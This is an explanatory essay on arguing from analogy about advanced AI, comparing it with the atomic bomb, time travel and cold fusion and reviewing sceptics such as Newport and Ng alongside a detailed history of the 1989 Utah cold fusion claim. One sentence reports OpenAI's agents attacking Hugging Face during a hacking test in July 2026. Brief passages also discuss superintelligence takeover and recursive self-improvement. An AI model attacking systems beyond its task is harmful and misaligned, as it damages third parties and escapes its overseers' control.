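# Comparing AI with the atomic bomb, cold fusion and time travel: what each analogy implies for preparation

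## What it means to compare AI with an earlier technology

People debating how to prepare for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history. Some compare AI to the atomic bomb, which physicists and engineers built within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission. Others compare it to cold fusion, a claimed breakthrough that other laboratories could not confirm, or to time travel. Each comparison implies a view about how much money, legislation and attention a society should devote now to a technology that does not yet exist.

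Preparation takes resources whether or not the technology arrives, and some of it is of little use if done late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for starting early because, if AI greatly speeds up change, societies will have to settle large questions faster than their institutions can deliberate, with little time for trial and error. Very capable AI might help with some of those questions, but others will come up before it exists. Many researchers doubt that the change is close enough to justify this urgency. Fortune (2025) reported that they regard the forecasts of AI company leaders as marketing, and that such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

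Both sides use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive field. Neither definition requires consciousness, emotions or a will of its own. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls AGI a thought experiment or a placeholder. He warns against circular definitions, since anyone who defines AGI as a new form of life that grows far more intelligent with more computing power has already assumed much of the conclusion. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that recent claims of success depend on redefining AGI. Two people can therefore agree on everything a given system does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

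### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An analogy is a mapping. It pairs the parts of a familiar case with the parts of a less familiar one, so that knowledge about the familiar case suggests something about the other. Here the familiar case is an earlier technology or event, the *source case*, and the less familiar one is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument:

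1. The source case resembles the target in certain known respects.
2. The source case has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it.

The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when an analogy supports its conclusion. Counting resemblances does not work as a rule, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion.

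The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for which resemblances people carry over in an analogy. One of her examples is "Heat is like water", used to explain why a warm house cools down in winter. The listener pairs water with heat, a vessel with the house and the vessel's lid with the roof. The listener then drops the attributes of single objects, such as the wetness of water, and tries to keep relations between objects, such as the vessel containing the water. Among relations, the listener prefers those that belong to a connected system, especially one held together by a higher-order relation such as "causes" or "implies". Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*.

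Suppose the listener knows two things about vessels of water. A vessel may have a lid on top, and a punctured vessel leaks. The lid is an isolated fact about where things are. The leak comes with its cause attached, and in a simplified version of Gentner's notation it carries over like this:

- Source: CAUSE [puncture (vessel) and contain (vessel, water); flow from (water, vessel)]
- Target: CAUSE [puncture (house) and contain (house, heat); flow from (heat, house)]

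The second line is useful because it gives the owner of the house a reason to look for gaps in the walls. It also shows why a shared cause supports a conclusion when a shared surface feature does not. If a warm house has a gap, the gap will cause it to lose heat, but nothing similar follows from the lid. In the same way, the wartime bomb project and some AI laboratories share large budgets, secrecy and a small group of brilliant people, but these features give no reason to expect anything like an explosion. A process in AI development that feeds on its own output, as a nuclear chain reaction does, would give some reason to expect one.

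Gentner's theory describes how people interpret an analogy, and she treats the truth of the result as a separate matter. A closer match can even weaken a conclusion, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, and therefore more like Antarctica. A purely structural measure would make present-day Mars the better candidate for life, even though cold hinders life.

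The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed what is probably the most practical test for dealing with this problem. The person making the argument must first explain how, in the source case, the known similarities are linked to the feature that is supposed to carry over. A critic then looks for a difference in the target case that breaks that link. Only a difference of this kind, a *disanalogy* in the relevant sense, counts against the argument.

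Comparing heat to a fluid helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction, until they discovered that heat, unlike water, is not conserved. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. The encyclopedia objects, rightly it seems, that what counts as essential should depend on the argument being made. A steam engine turns heat into work, so its designer needs to know that heat is not conserved, but someone sealing a draughty window can still think of heat as water. Similarly, the question of whether AI is like the atomic bomb has no useful answer until we know what conclusion someone wants to draw from the comparison.

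People do not always choose the best past case for a comparison. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reviews experiments showing that people usually recall cases by surface similarity. In a study by Trench and Minervino, participants had to write a persuasive analogy for a scenario whose underlying structure matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Expertise in a field makes people better at recalling cases by structure alone. But rival powers and secretive laboratories will bring the bomb to mind whether or not it is the right comparison for AI, so the ease of recalling it is poor evidence that the comparison is right.

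### The bomb, cold fusion and time travel

Some leading physicists dismissed the practical use of atomic energy in the 1930s. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that between those years, scientists recognized that a bomb was possible in theory, and some tried to control or prevent it. People who compare AI with the atomic bomb usually conclude that a society should prepare before the technology works.

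In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop apparatus. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and physicists largely abandoned the claim. Comparing AI with cold fusion implies waiting for independent confirmation.

Nobody knows how to build a machine that would carry a person into the past, and the laws of physics may forbid it. If AGI is like time travel in these respects, it makes sense to ignore it.

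People also ignore technologies for other reasons, and often confuse those reasons. Scientific American quotes Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese search company Baidu, who likened the fear of an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Overpopulation on Mars is physically possible but a long way off. A safety researcher commenting on Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* distinguishes between distant and impossible technologies. The commenter agrees that superintelligence will not come within five years and that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, do not lead to it. But the commenter strenuously denies that this is a reason to stop discussing it, and asks Newport to say openly if he thinks it impossible, "like time-travel". The distinction matters because an impossible technology never needs preparation, while a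 distant one may need it now if preparing takes decades.

### Six questions

The three pieces of advice answer different questions, although they look like rival answers to the same one. A full list has six questions. Electricity and the later history of nuclear weapons provide source cases for the questions that the three comparisons leave open.

| Question about AI | Source case that bears on it | What the answer changes |
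|---|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Time travel | Whether any preparation makes sense |
| Is the evidence of progress real? | Cold fusion | How much weight to give to announcements and test scores |
| Can people foresee it? | The atomic bomb before 1945 | Whether a warning will come in time to act on |
| Would it arrive suddenly? | Chain reactions and the jump in explosive power | Whether institutions can adjust once the change has begun |
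| How fast would its effects spread? | Electricity and other general-purpose technologies (technologies used across most of the economy) | How long workers, firms and regulators have |
| Can anyone control it? | Nuclear deterrence and arms control | Which laws, treaties and safeguards are worth building |

The first question is whether AGI is possible, because the others arise only if it is. Evans knows of no law of physics that AGI would violate, and adds that nobody knows how to build it. He thinks the experts who say "perhaps" and those who say "perhaps, but probably not" are both relying on instinct. Someone who rejects the comparison with time travel has settled very little, because they still have to form a view on the five remaining rows.

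The question about evidence is partly whether results can be reproduced and partly whether they support the claim made for them. Cold fusion fits the first part better, because other laboratories could not reproduce the Utah results. Marcus does not make that complaint about AI. He accepts that language models do well on benchmarks, write fluently in many fields and have in some cases solved open problems in mathematics, but he denies that success on individual tasks, however impressive, amounts to general intelligence. An independent laboratory could reproduce every test result without weakening his argument.

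Writers on AI policy already accept a comparison for one purpose and reject it for another. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, because failures may be catastrophic and irreversible, and the same tool can be used for peaceful or hostile ends. It drops the comparison when discussing how the technology spreads, because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a trained AI model spreads cheaply once its developers release the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

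*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model for governing military AI and gives three reasons: the stakes are comparable, the nuclear case offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could verify, and AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. The first two reasons bear on whether nuclear lessons carry over to AI. The third makes the argument easier to follow, which is a fair aim in a position paper, but it doesn't support the idea that an AI treaty would work as a nuclear one has.

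Hatz found the same division across 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some scholars use it to study the early control of a new technology, others to study rivalry between states, international institutions or domestic safety rules. They tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, but they still use other parts of the nuclear record. Hatz defends this because differences can be instructive too. For example, it is useful to know that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives less support to a forecast that AI will follow the path of the bomb, because that forecast requires the relevant causes to match.

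A person can consistently accept some of these comparisons and reject others. Someone might reject the comparison with time travel because they think AGI is possible, but largely accept cold fusion as a warning about announcements because they think most company announcements run ahead of the evidence. They might also accept the comparison with the bomb on how poorly experts foresee a technology, because they think experts will misjudge AGI's arrival by many years. For the speed of its effects, they might prefer a comparison with electricity, because they think firms will then need decades to reorganize around AGI. An opponent who says "AI is like the bomb" may disagree with only one of these judgments, and the two could argue for a long time before noticing which one.

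### One past case or many

A comparison with one earlier technology can show that a possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but it is much less clear whether it can show how likely that possibility is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these two uses of analogy and advises against treating them as one. The atomic bomb, for example, proves that a technology can arrive a few years after eminent scientists dismissed it, but not how often that happens.

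To forecast AI's progress from earlier technologies, a forecaster needs a *reference class*, a group of past cases similar enough to AI to estimate its chances from their record, and a *base rate*, how often the outcome occurred in that group. In a hypothetical example, if researchers reached 4 of 20 comparable goals within two decades, the base rate is 20%. Forecasters take the *outside view* when they start from this record, and the *inside view* when they start from the details of the case itself, such as how fast AI systems are improving, what they still cannot do, and how much computing power their developers can buy. People who take only the inside view tend to overlook how similar projects turned out, but relying only on the outside view can mean missing a real difference between this project and its predecessors.

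The choice of reference class is open to dispute, since AI could be classed with weapons projects, general-purpose technologies or ambitious research goals, and each class may have its own base rate. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* alone lists 55 analogies for AI, so someone who wants a source case with a particular ending can probably find one. The bomb and cold fusion are especially prone to this misuse because their outcomes are well known. Anyone who classes AI with the bomb because the bomb succeeded, or with cold fusion because it failed, has assumed the outcome that is in dispute. A fair comparison has to use what people could have known at the time, and in early 1939 physicists could not have known whether a fission weapon would work.

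Counting many technologies, as the researcher Tom Davidson has done for AGI, makes an estimate depend less on how any one of them turned out. Forecasters still have to judge which technologies to count and how far the specifics of AI should move the estimate from the base rate.

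## Time travel and cloned dinosaurs: is advanced AI possible at all?

Sceptics about superintelligence often compare it with something absurd, but each comparison implies a different objection. Time travel may violate the laws of physics. Cloning a Tyrannosaurus would not, but nobody knows how to do it. Overpopulation on Mars could happen one day, but so far in the future that working on it now would be a waste. Evidence against one of these objections may not weaken the other two.

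*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than thirty objections to worrying about AI and keeps these three separate. It lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among the technical objections, and "No Obvious Path" and "Too Far" among objections about priorities. Roman Yampolskiy is a partisan who likens his opponents to people who deny climate change, but his classification is useful. He also observes that most people who call superintelligence impossible give it a very small probability rather than zero.

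### Travel to the past

Physicists have not shown that travel to the past is impossible. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter and energy curve space and time. Some solutions of its equations contain *closed timelike curves*, which are paths that would return a traveller to the place and moment of departure without exceeding the speed of light. The logician Kurt Gödel found such a solution in 1949 for a universe that rotates as a whole, which ours does not seem to do. Proposals for making such a path, for example with a wormhole, usually need negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce in quantity.

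In 1992 Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from forming. Calculations suggested that quantum effects would grow without limit just as a time machine was about to form, and might destroy it. His *chronology protection conjecture* is still unproven. A proof would probably require a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, which physicists do not have.

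The case against time travel therefore rests on a plausible principle that would forbid it and the lack of any known example. Neither reason applies well to AI. Evans knows of no law of physics that AGI would violate, and there are billions of examples of human-level intelligence.

### The argument from the human brain

The safety researcher who asked Newport to say whether he thinks superintelligence impossible "like time-travel" relies on those examples. The comment thread identifies the researcher only as Steven. His argument has five steps:

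1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems that work by algorithms, although nobody has discovered these algorithms yet.
3. Computer chips could run the same algorithms.
4. So a machine can have general intelligence.
5. Chips could run the algorithms much faster and on a much larger scale, and the result would be superintelligence.

The first step and the physical half of the second are hard to dispute. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 20 watts, so some arrangement of ordinary matter can do everything the definition of AGI requires. This seems enough to reject the comparison between AGI and time travel. The later steps of the argument need more support.

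One objection to step 3 is that intelligence may need living tissue. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly lists five assumptions that he says have no evidence behind them, though he allows that they may turn out to be true. One is that people can make human intelligence in silicon. Kelly is right that a brain shows only what brain tissue can do. Most computer scientists would answer that a computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory, but this is an assumption rather than a theorem. If it is false, engineers might still build an intelligent machine from some other material.

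A more ambitious objection comes from mathematics. A reader commenting on Newport's September 2026 essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, maintains that superintelligent machines are impossible by any definition. The reader draws on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Let F be a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and could be listed by a computer. Gödel proved in 1931 that there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose hold that a human mathematician can still see that G is true, and so can do something that a machine restricted to F cannot.

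The trouble is in how the mathematician comes to know G. What anyone can prove is a conditional:

- If F is consistent, then G is true.

A machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude G from it, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. If F captured everything a human mind can prove, it would be too complicated for anyone to check its consistency. The same difficulty affects the comment's appeal to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. No computer can do this, but nobody has shown that people can either.

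The comment also defines a superintelligent machine as one that never makes mistakes and surpasses people in all areas. The usual definition doesn't require infallibility. The comment concedes that fallible machines might outperform people at most economically valuable work, and calls such machines AGI. Penrose himself thinks that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, step 3 fails for ordinary chips, but a machine that used the same physics might still succeed.

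### Cost, date and the ceiling

Probably the best reply to the brain argument accepts its conclusion but denies that much follows from it. Another commenter on Newport's first essay points out that if the brain is purely physical, mind reading and copying a mind into a computer should also be possible. The commenter doubts anyone is near mind reading, and adds that working out exactly how the brain works may be incredibly difficult.

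Older technologies support this caution. Birds had always shown that something heavier than air can fly, but the first powered aeroplane flew only in 1903. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, but engineers have yet to build a commercial fusion power plant. In both cases, the natural example showed that the technology was possible but gave almost no information about when it would arrive. Aeroplanes did not copy the flapping of birds, and AI developers may not need to copy the brain. But if they use a different method, the brain's 20 watts do not indicate what their machines will cost to run, let alone what it will cost to find the method.

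The brain argument also sets a minimum for what matter can do but gives little evidence about the maximum. Kelly doubts that intelligence can grow without limit. Yampolskiy replies that limits on self-improving software are no problem as long as they lie above human capabilities. Advanced AI does not need limitless intelligence, but his reply leaves open the possibility that the limit lies only slightly above the human level. In that case, AGI would be possible but superintelligence would not.

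Steven's step 5 relies on speed and scale to answer that worry. Suppose a machine reasons as well as a good scientist and a hundred times faster. It would do a year's thinking in less than four days, and thousands of copies could work at once. But a six-month drug trial would still take six months. Speed helps most where progress is limited mainly by thinking, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is less clear that speed would amount to superintelligence in nearly every field.

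Evidence that machines can outperform the best people in single fields has become stronger. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* treats the hypothesis as proved, and reports that Anthropic has cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds up, it will be hard to maintain that human ability is the ceiling in mathematics, but it would still be unclear whether one machine can outperform people in nearly everything.

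### Newport's Tyrannosaurus

Newport, a computer scientist, wrote the first essay in late 2025 in response to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the machines could do this without hating people, just as builders destroy an ant heap to make room for a skyscraper. Newport objects that Yudkowsky describes what superintelligent machines would do without explaining how anyone would build them.

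Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why cloning dinosaurs is close, and they would laugh if the speaker could offer only wild extrapolation and a sense that genetics is moving fast. For AI, the usual answer is recursive self-improvement, in which a machine slightly smarter than people builds a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this a sleight of hand because it doesn't explain how to build the first machine.

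Newport is right to ask for an explanation from anyone who claims that superintelligence is coming soon, but it is less clear that work on safeguards should wait for one. That depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how much warning the builders will get, neither of which Newport discusses. The problem doesn't come up in his example because a paddock takes months to build, while a young Tyrannosaurus would take years to grow.

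Cloning a dinosaur also differs from building AI because the genetic information it requires is almost certainly gone. The oldest DNA that researchers have recovered is roughly two million years old, while Tyrannosaurus died out 66 million years ago. Working examples of intelligence still exist, and anyone can study them. By Bartha's test, this difference counts against a claim that AGI is impossible, but it does little to weaken Newport's actual conclusion that nobody has a realistic plan for building it.

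Steven replies with a different example. He imagines tens of thousands of experts spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Almost everyone agrees that it will happen eventually; enthusiasts expect it in five years and sceptics in about fifteen. Some founders of the field warn that the animals could quite possibly cause human extinction. Steven thinks that people in that situation should certainly be giving talks about fences, and it is hard to disagree.

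Expert opinion is better evidence than spending, particularly when it comes from people who doubt the current method. Spending shows what investors believe, but alchemists put centuries of work into making gold by chemical means, which never worked. Steven names three researchers who are sceptical of large language models, François Chollet, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, and says that they still consider superintelligence plausible or even likely within twenty years. Steven's own guess is about 50%. He would accept anything from 20% to 80% as reasonable, but not 95% confidence that superintelligence is more than twenty years away.

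The commenter who raised mind reading replies that such forecasts rest mainly on "vibes", and that similar ones have failed. People in the 2010s expected self-driving cars to take off by the 2020s, and fusion reactors always seem to be fifteen years away. These failures are good reasons to distrust a predicted date, but poor reasons to think the technology will never come. By September 2026, Newport himself listed cars that drive through crowded city streets among the most impressive AI systems.

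Much of this dispute is about what "no known route" covers. Steven agrees with Newport that language models will not lead to superintelligence. He thinks researchers will look for another kind of AI that can, and that twenty years is long enough to invent and develop several. Newport stresses in the September 2026 essay that AI is not the same thing as language models. But he argues mostly about what today's companies can build, and we can infer little from that about what a different method might achieve in 2040.

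### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison was about how far off superintelligence is and whether working on it now is useful, and he did not present it as impossible. In a 2015 interview reprinted in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that overpopulation on Mars might be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, with people dying of pollution, but that working on it today would not be productive. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, though he added that he did not know. He also expected that computers would eventually be capable of creativity.

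Ng's evidence that human-level AI was far off was machine translation. Translation systems had read nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. Language models have since become much better translators while still reading far more than any person does. So the contrast Ng noticed was real but a poor guide to how well machines would translate a decade later.

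Ng's claim about usefulness is separate from his claim about distance. He said that the danger was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. But researchers could be unable to work productively on a problem twenty years away, if they have nothing to experiment on, and still make progress on one a century away. Yampolskiy answers that safety researchers have already published a great deal, including his own work, but people can write about a subject without producing results that help. His argument against the claim about distance is better. He says that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence.

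Ng was also arguing against the idea that software will turn evil, which few safety researchers expect. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, classifies his own reply to Ng under "timelines" and "malevolence confusion". Yudkowsky's builders bear the ants no malice, so an objection to evil machines does not apply to that example. Still, when Ng repeated the Mars line in March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to committees studying the matter, as long as he did not have to join one.

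### What the sceptics say in 2026

Newport has not changed his mind about the prospects. He wrote in September 2026 that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligent machines, or knows whether they are possible, and that many key innovations would have to come first. This partly answers Steven's question. Despite "fairy tale" in the essay's title, Newport is undecided about whether superintelligence is possible and confident only that it is a long way off.

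Newport's supporting evidence has changed more than his conclusion. In 2025 he pointed to coding models that struggled to go beyond simple demonstrations. His 2026 essay says that millions of software developers use AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, every day with few problems. One reader objected that the leading models could not score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that does not rely on language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another reader answered that such benchmarks test knowledge within narrow bounds, not raw intelligence. If the gain is even roughly as large as the first reader says, the claim that we have "no idea" how to build superintelligence is harder to defend, although a high score on one test is not a plan for building it.

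Newport has changed his mind about what to do. He now wants intervention against the leading companies because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing code and AI models, by OpenAI's agents during a test of hacking ability. On 23 November, Newport (2026) still referred in *Study Hacks* to his "sustained criticism" of Anthropic's beliefs.

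Ng's verdict is also the same, but he supports it differently. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports an interview of September 2026 in which he accepted that AI brings real risks, such as cyberattacks, and called for better testing and safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he compared AI with aviation. Engineers cannot control aeroplanes perfectly, but they made them safe by finding and fixing one problem after another, and Ng said that AI is now in the middle of that process. This is a considerable move from 2015, when he could see nothing productive to do about dangerous AI, though he still considers extinction a ridiculous idea. Aviation is a reassuring model only if people are still able to learn from each failure, which those who fear superintelligence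 deny.

Ng also accuses companies of spreading fear to attract publicity and investors and to burden competitors with regulation. Conversely, Yampolskiy says that people who earn their living from AI have a motive to deny its dangers. Both motives probably exist, but neither affects whether superintelligence is possible.

Other well-known sceptics have mostly held their positions. Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* reported in September 2026 that Marcus, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still doubt that today's neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. Their doubt concerns current methods and the near future, so someone who shares it can still expect superintelligence later.

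### What each claim would mean for preparation

If superintelligence is impossible, any law or laboratory devoted to controlling it is a waste, but acting on this requires good grounds for believing it is impossible. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, begins with a case from 1945. Physicists preparing the first atomic test asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, since two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. They calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, because the burning gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, and went ahead. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, because no equation links the design of a machine to how intelligent it will be. Even if superintelligence is impossible, companies that try to build it could still cause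 the harm that Newport fears.

If superintelligence is possible but nobody knows a route, a society should watch for one and decide in advance what would count as finding it. Newport says he will worry once someone convinces him that dinosaur cloning is close, but he does not say which results would convince him about AI. While the route is unknown, some precautions also require people to give up little. The commenter who raised mind reading favours a worldwide ban on superintelligence, partly because, unlike a ban on stronger language models, it would not take away anything people are close to having. Another reader, a computer engineer who is very sceptical of current AI, would like treaties in place early, and imagines what a similar effort might have achieved before the first nuclear weapon.

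If superintelligence is possible but too remote to worry about yet, nearly all effort should go to problems that already exist, as Ng recommended in 2015 when he called the loss of jobs a bigger worry. How remote it has to be to justify this depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose researchers need thirty years to develop a reliable method of control. If superintelligence is two hundred years away, they can leave the work to later generations, but if it is forty years away, they have to start within ten.

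## Cold fusion: is the evidence of progress real?

A society watching for a route to superintelligence needs a way to tell real advances from false ones. Most scientists had stopped believing the Utah cold fusion announcement by the end of 1989, and anyone who calls AI the new cold fusion expects its reported successes to be discredited too. The chemists' critics had specific reasons for disbelief, and we can check whether those reasons apply to AI.

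### The Utah experiment

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Because nuclei repel each other, fusion normally takes temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Fleischmann, one of the world's leading electrochemists, and Pons hoped to avoid the need for such heat by using palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They thought it might squeeze together the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until some fused.

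They spent about $100,000 of their own money on a small apparatus. It had a palladium electrode in a cell of heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, and a calorimeter to measure heat. Their argument for fusion went roughly like this:

1. An electric current splits the heavy water and drives deuterium into the palladium over several weeks.
2. Most of the time, the cell stays at about 30 °C and gives off as much power as it takes in.
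3. In some cells the temperature suddenly rises to about 50 °C and stays there for two days or more, although nobody has changed the input.
4. During these periods the cell gives off significantly more power than it takes in, and more heat than any chemical reaction could supply.
5. So the extra heat must come from nuclear reactions.

The case for excess heat depends almost entirely on step 4, where the chemists had to calculate the power, allowing for the energy in the gas that bubbled out of the cell. If some of the deuterium and oxygen recombined before escaping, the cell would be warmer than they had calculated, and the difference would look like excess heat.

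Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, was working on related experiments, and his team and Pons and Fleischmann's had apparently agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March 1989. But the University of Utah wanted the credit for the discovery, and Pons and Fleischmann held a press conference on 23 March instead. They told reporters that they had confirmed the result dozens of times and that seawater could supply the fuel. Physicists in several countries then tried to repeat the experiment, although nobody had published a full protocol.

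### The missing neutrons

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they can produce three different sets of products:

- helium-3 and a neutron, with 3.3 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, about half the time
- tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and a proton, with 4.0 MeV, about half the time
- helium-4 and a gamma ray, with 23.8 MeV, very rarely

Deuterium fusion releases an average of about 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, per reaction. A cell that produces one watt of heat this way therefore needs about 1.7 trillion reactions a second and should emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That much radiation would kill a person standing next to the cell within hours. Pons and Fleischmann claimed watts of heat but remained in good health, and they reported many millions of times too few neutrons to account for it.

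Heat can come from many sources and is easy to mismeasure. Neutrons of the right energy are a much more specific sign of fusion, so their absence was a serious problem for the claim. The chemists replied that most of the heat must come from some unknown nuclear process. A slide in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) sums up the proposed reaction as two deuterium nuclei turning into helium-4 and heat. For that to happen, the palladium would have to make a rare reaction common and also absorb the energy that normally leaves as a gamma ray, and there was no accepted theory of how it could.

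Even the evidence for the few neutrons was weak. The chemists' first paper showed a peak in the gamma rays that neutrons should have caused, but the peak came without the Compton edge that real gamma rays produce in a detector's readings. Physicists concluded that the peak was a mistake.

### Confirmations that did not last

At first, other laboratories seemed to confirm the claim. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and later that day a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons. Three days later the Georgia group withdrew its result because its neutron detectors gave false readings when they got warm. A Stanford team also reported excess heat, but it was only about one degree, which ordinary chemical differences between heavy and light water could explain. At the California Institute of Technology, Nathan Lewis tried many variations of the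 experiment and found no evidence of fusion.

On 1 May the American Physical Society held a session on cold fusion in Baltimore. Eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the claim dead, and the ninth abstained. Tritium measurements from Texas A&M sustained some hope until one of the researchers there traced the tritium to contaminated palladium.

Supporters could still produce a long list of successes. The National Cold Fusion Institute, which the state of Utah had set up with $4.5 million, counted 92 groups in 10 countries that had reported supporting evidence by September 1990. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when many laboratories attempt a delicate measurement, some will make errors in the hoped-for direction, and those are the ones that get listed. The institute refused to release evidence of its own, saying that this could endanger its patents. It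 closed in June 1991 without having found any excess heat.

Outsiders also had trouble examining the original work. Michael Salamon, a physicist at the University of Utah, and nine colleagues looked for radiation from Pons's own cells and found no sign of fusion. After they published this in 1990, a lawyer for Pons and Fleischmann threatened to sue the group unless it retracted the paper, but later apologized.

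### Two reviews and two later experiments

The US Department of Energy asked a panel of advisers to investigate cold fusion. According to Greco, its 25 members worked for six months, visited six laboratories and studied at least 114 articles and other communications. The Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported in July 1989 that the panel's draft called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the final version, followed in November. The panel opposed special funding for cold fusion but supported modest funding for well-focused experiments through the usual channels. This seems a sensible way to treat a claim that is probably false but would matter enormously if true.

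The US Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion for a second time in 2004, using 18 reviewers, and published the results in its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). Resilience's *Evidence on Cold Fusion Remains Inconclusive, New Review Finds* (2004) says that two-thirds of the reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions unconvincing, while almost all thought some aspects deserved further research. They split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess heat. Most of them, including some who accepted the heat, complained that nobody could repeat the effect reliably and that it had not grown in over a decade of work. Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) concluded that the claims were no more convincing than they had been fifteen years earlier.

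Google later funded a more careful attempt, a programme at several institutions to find out whether scientists had dismissed cold fusion too early. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme found no evidence of the effect. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* explains that one laboratory had seen excess heat in the 1990s only when it packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, and that this state is hard to maintain. The Google team therefore called continued scepticism justified but said it could not rule the phenomenon out entirely. This is fair, but it also shows how such a claim can survive almost any number of failed experiments, because a believer can always reply that the palladium held too little hydrogen.

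In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published a result in *Nature* that did involve fusion, palladium and electrochemistry. According to Nature Asia (2025), a small particle accelerator fired deuterium ions at a palladium target, where some of them stuck. Later ions struck the embedded deuterium, and a few of them fused. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell attached to the target, it pushed more deuterium into the metal, and the fusion rate rose by 15% on average. UBC Chemistry says that one volt had the same effect as 800 atmospheres of pressure.

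The 2025 apparatus used 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion. Its fusion came from fast ions hitting deuterium nuclei, a process physicists have known about since the 1930s, and electrolysis only gave the ions more nuclei to hit. In 1989, Fleischmann and Pons claimed that electrolysis alone, without a beam, made deuterium fuse fast enough to give off watts of heat.

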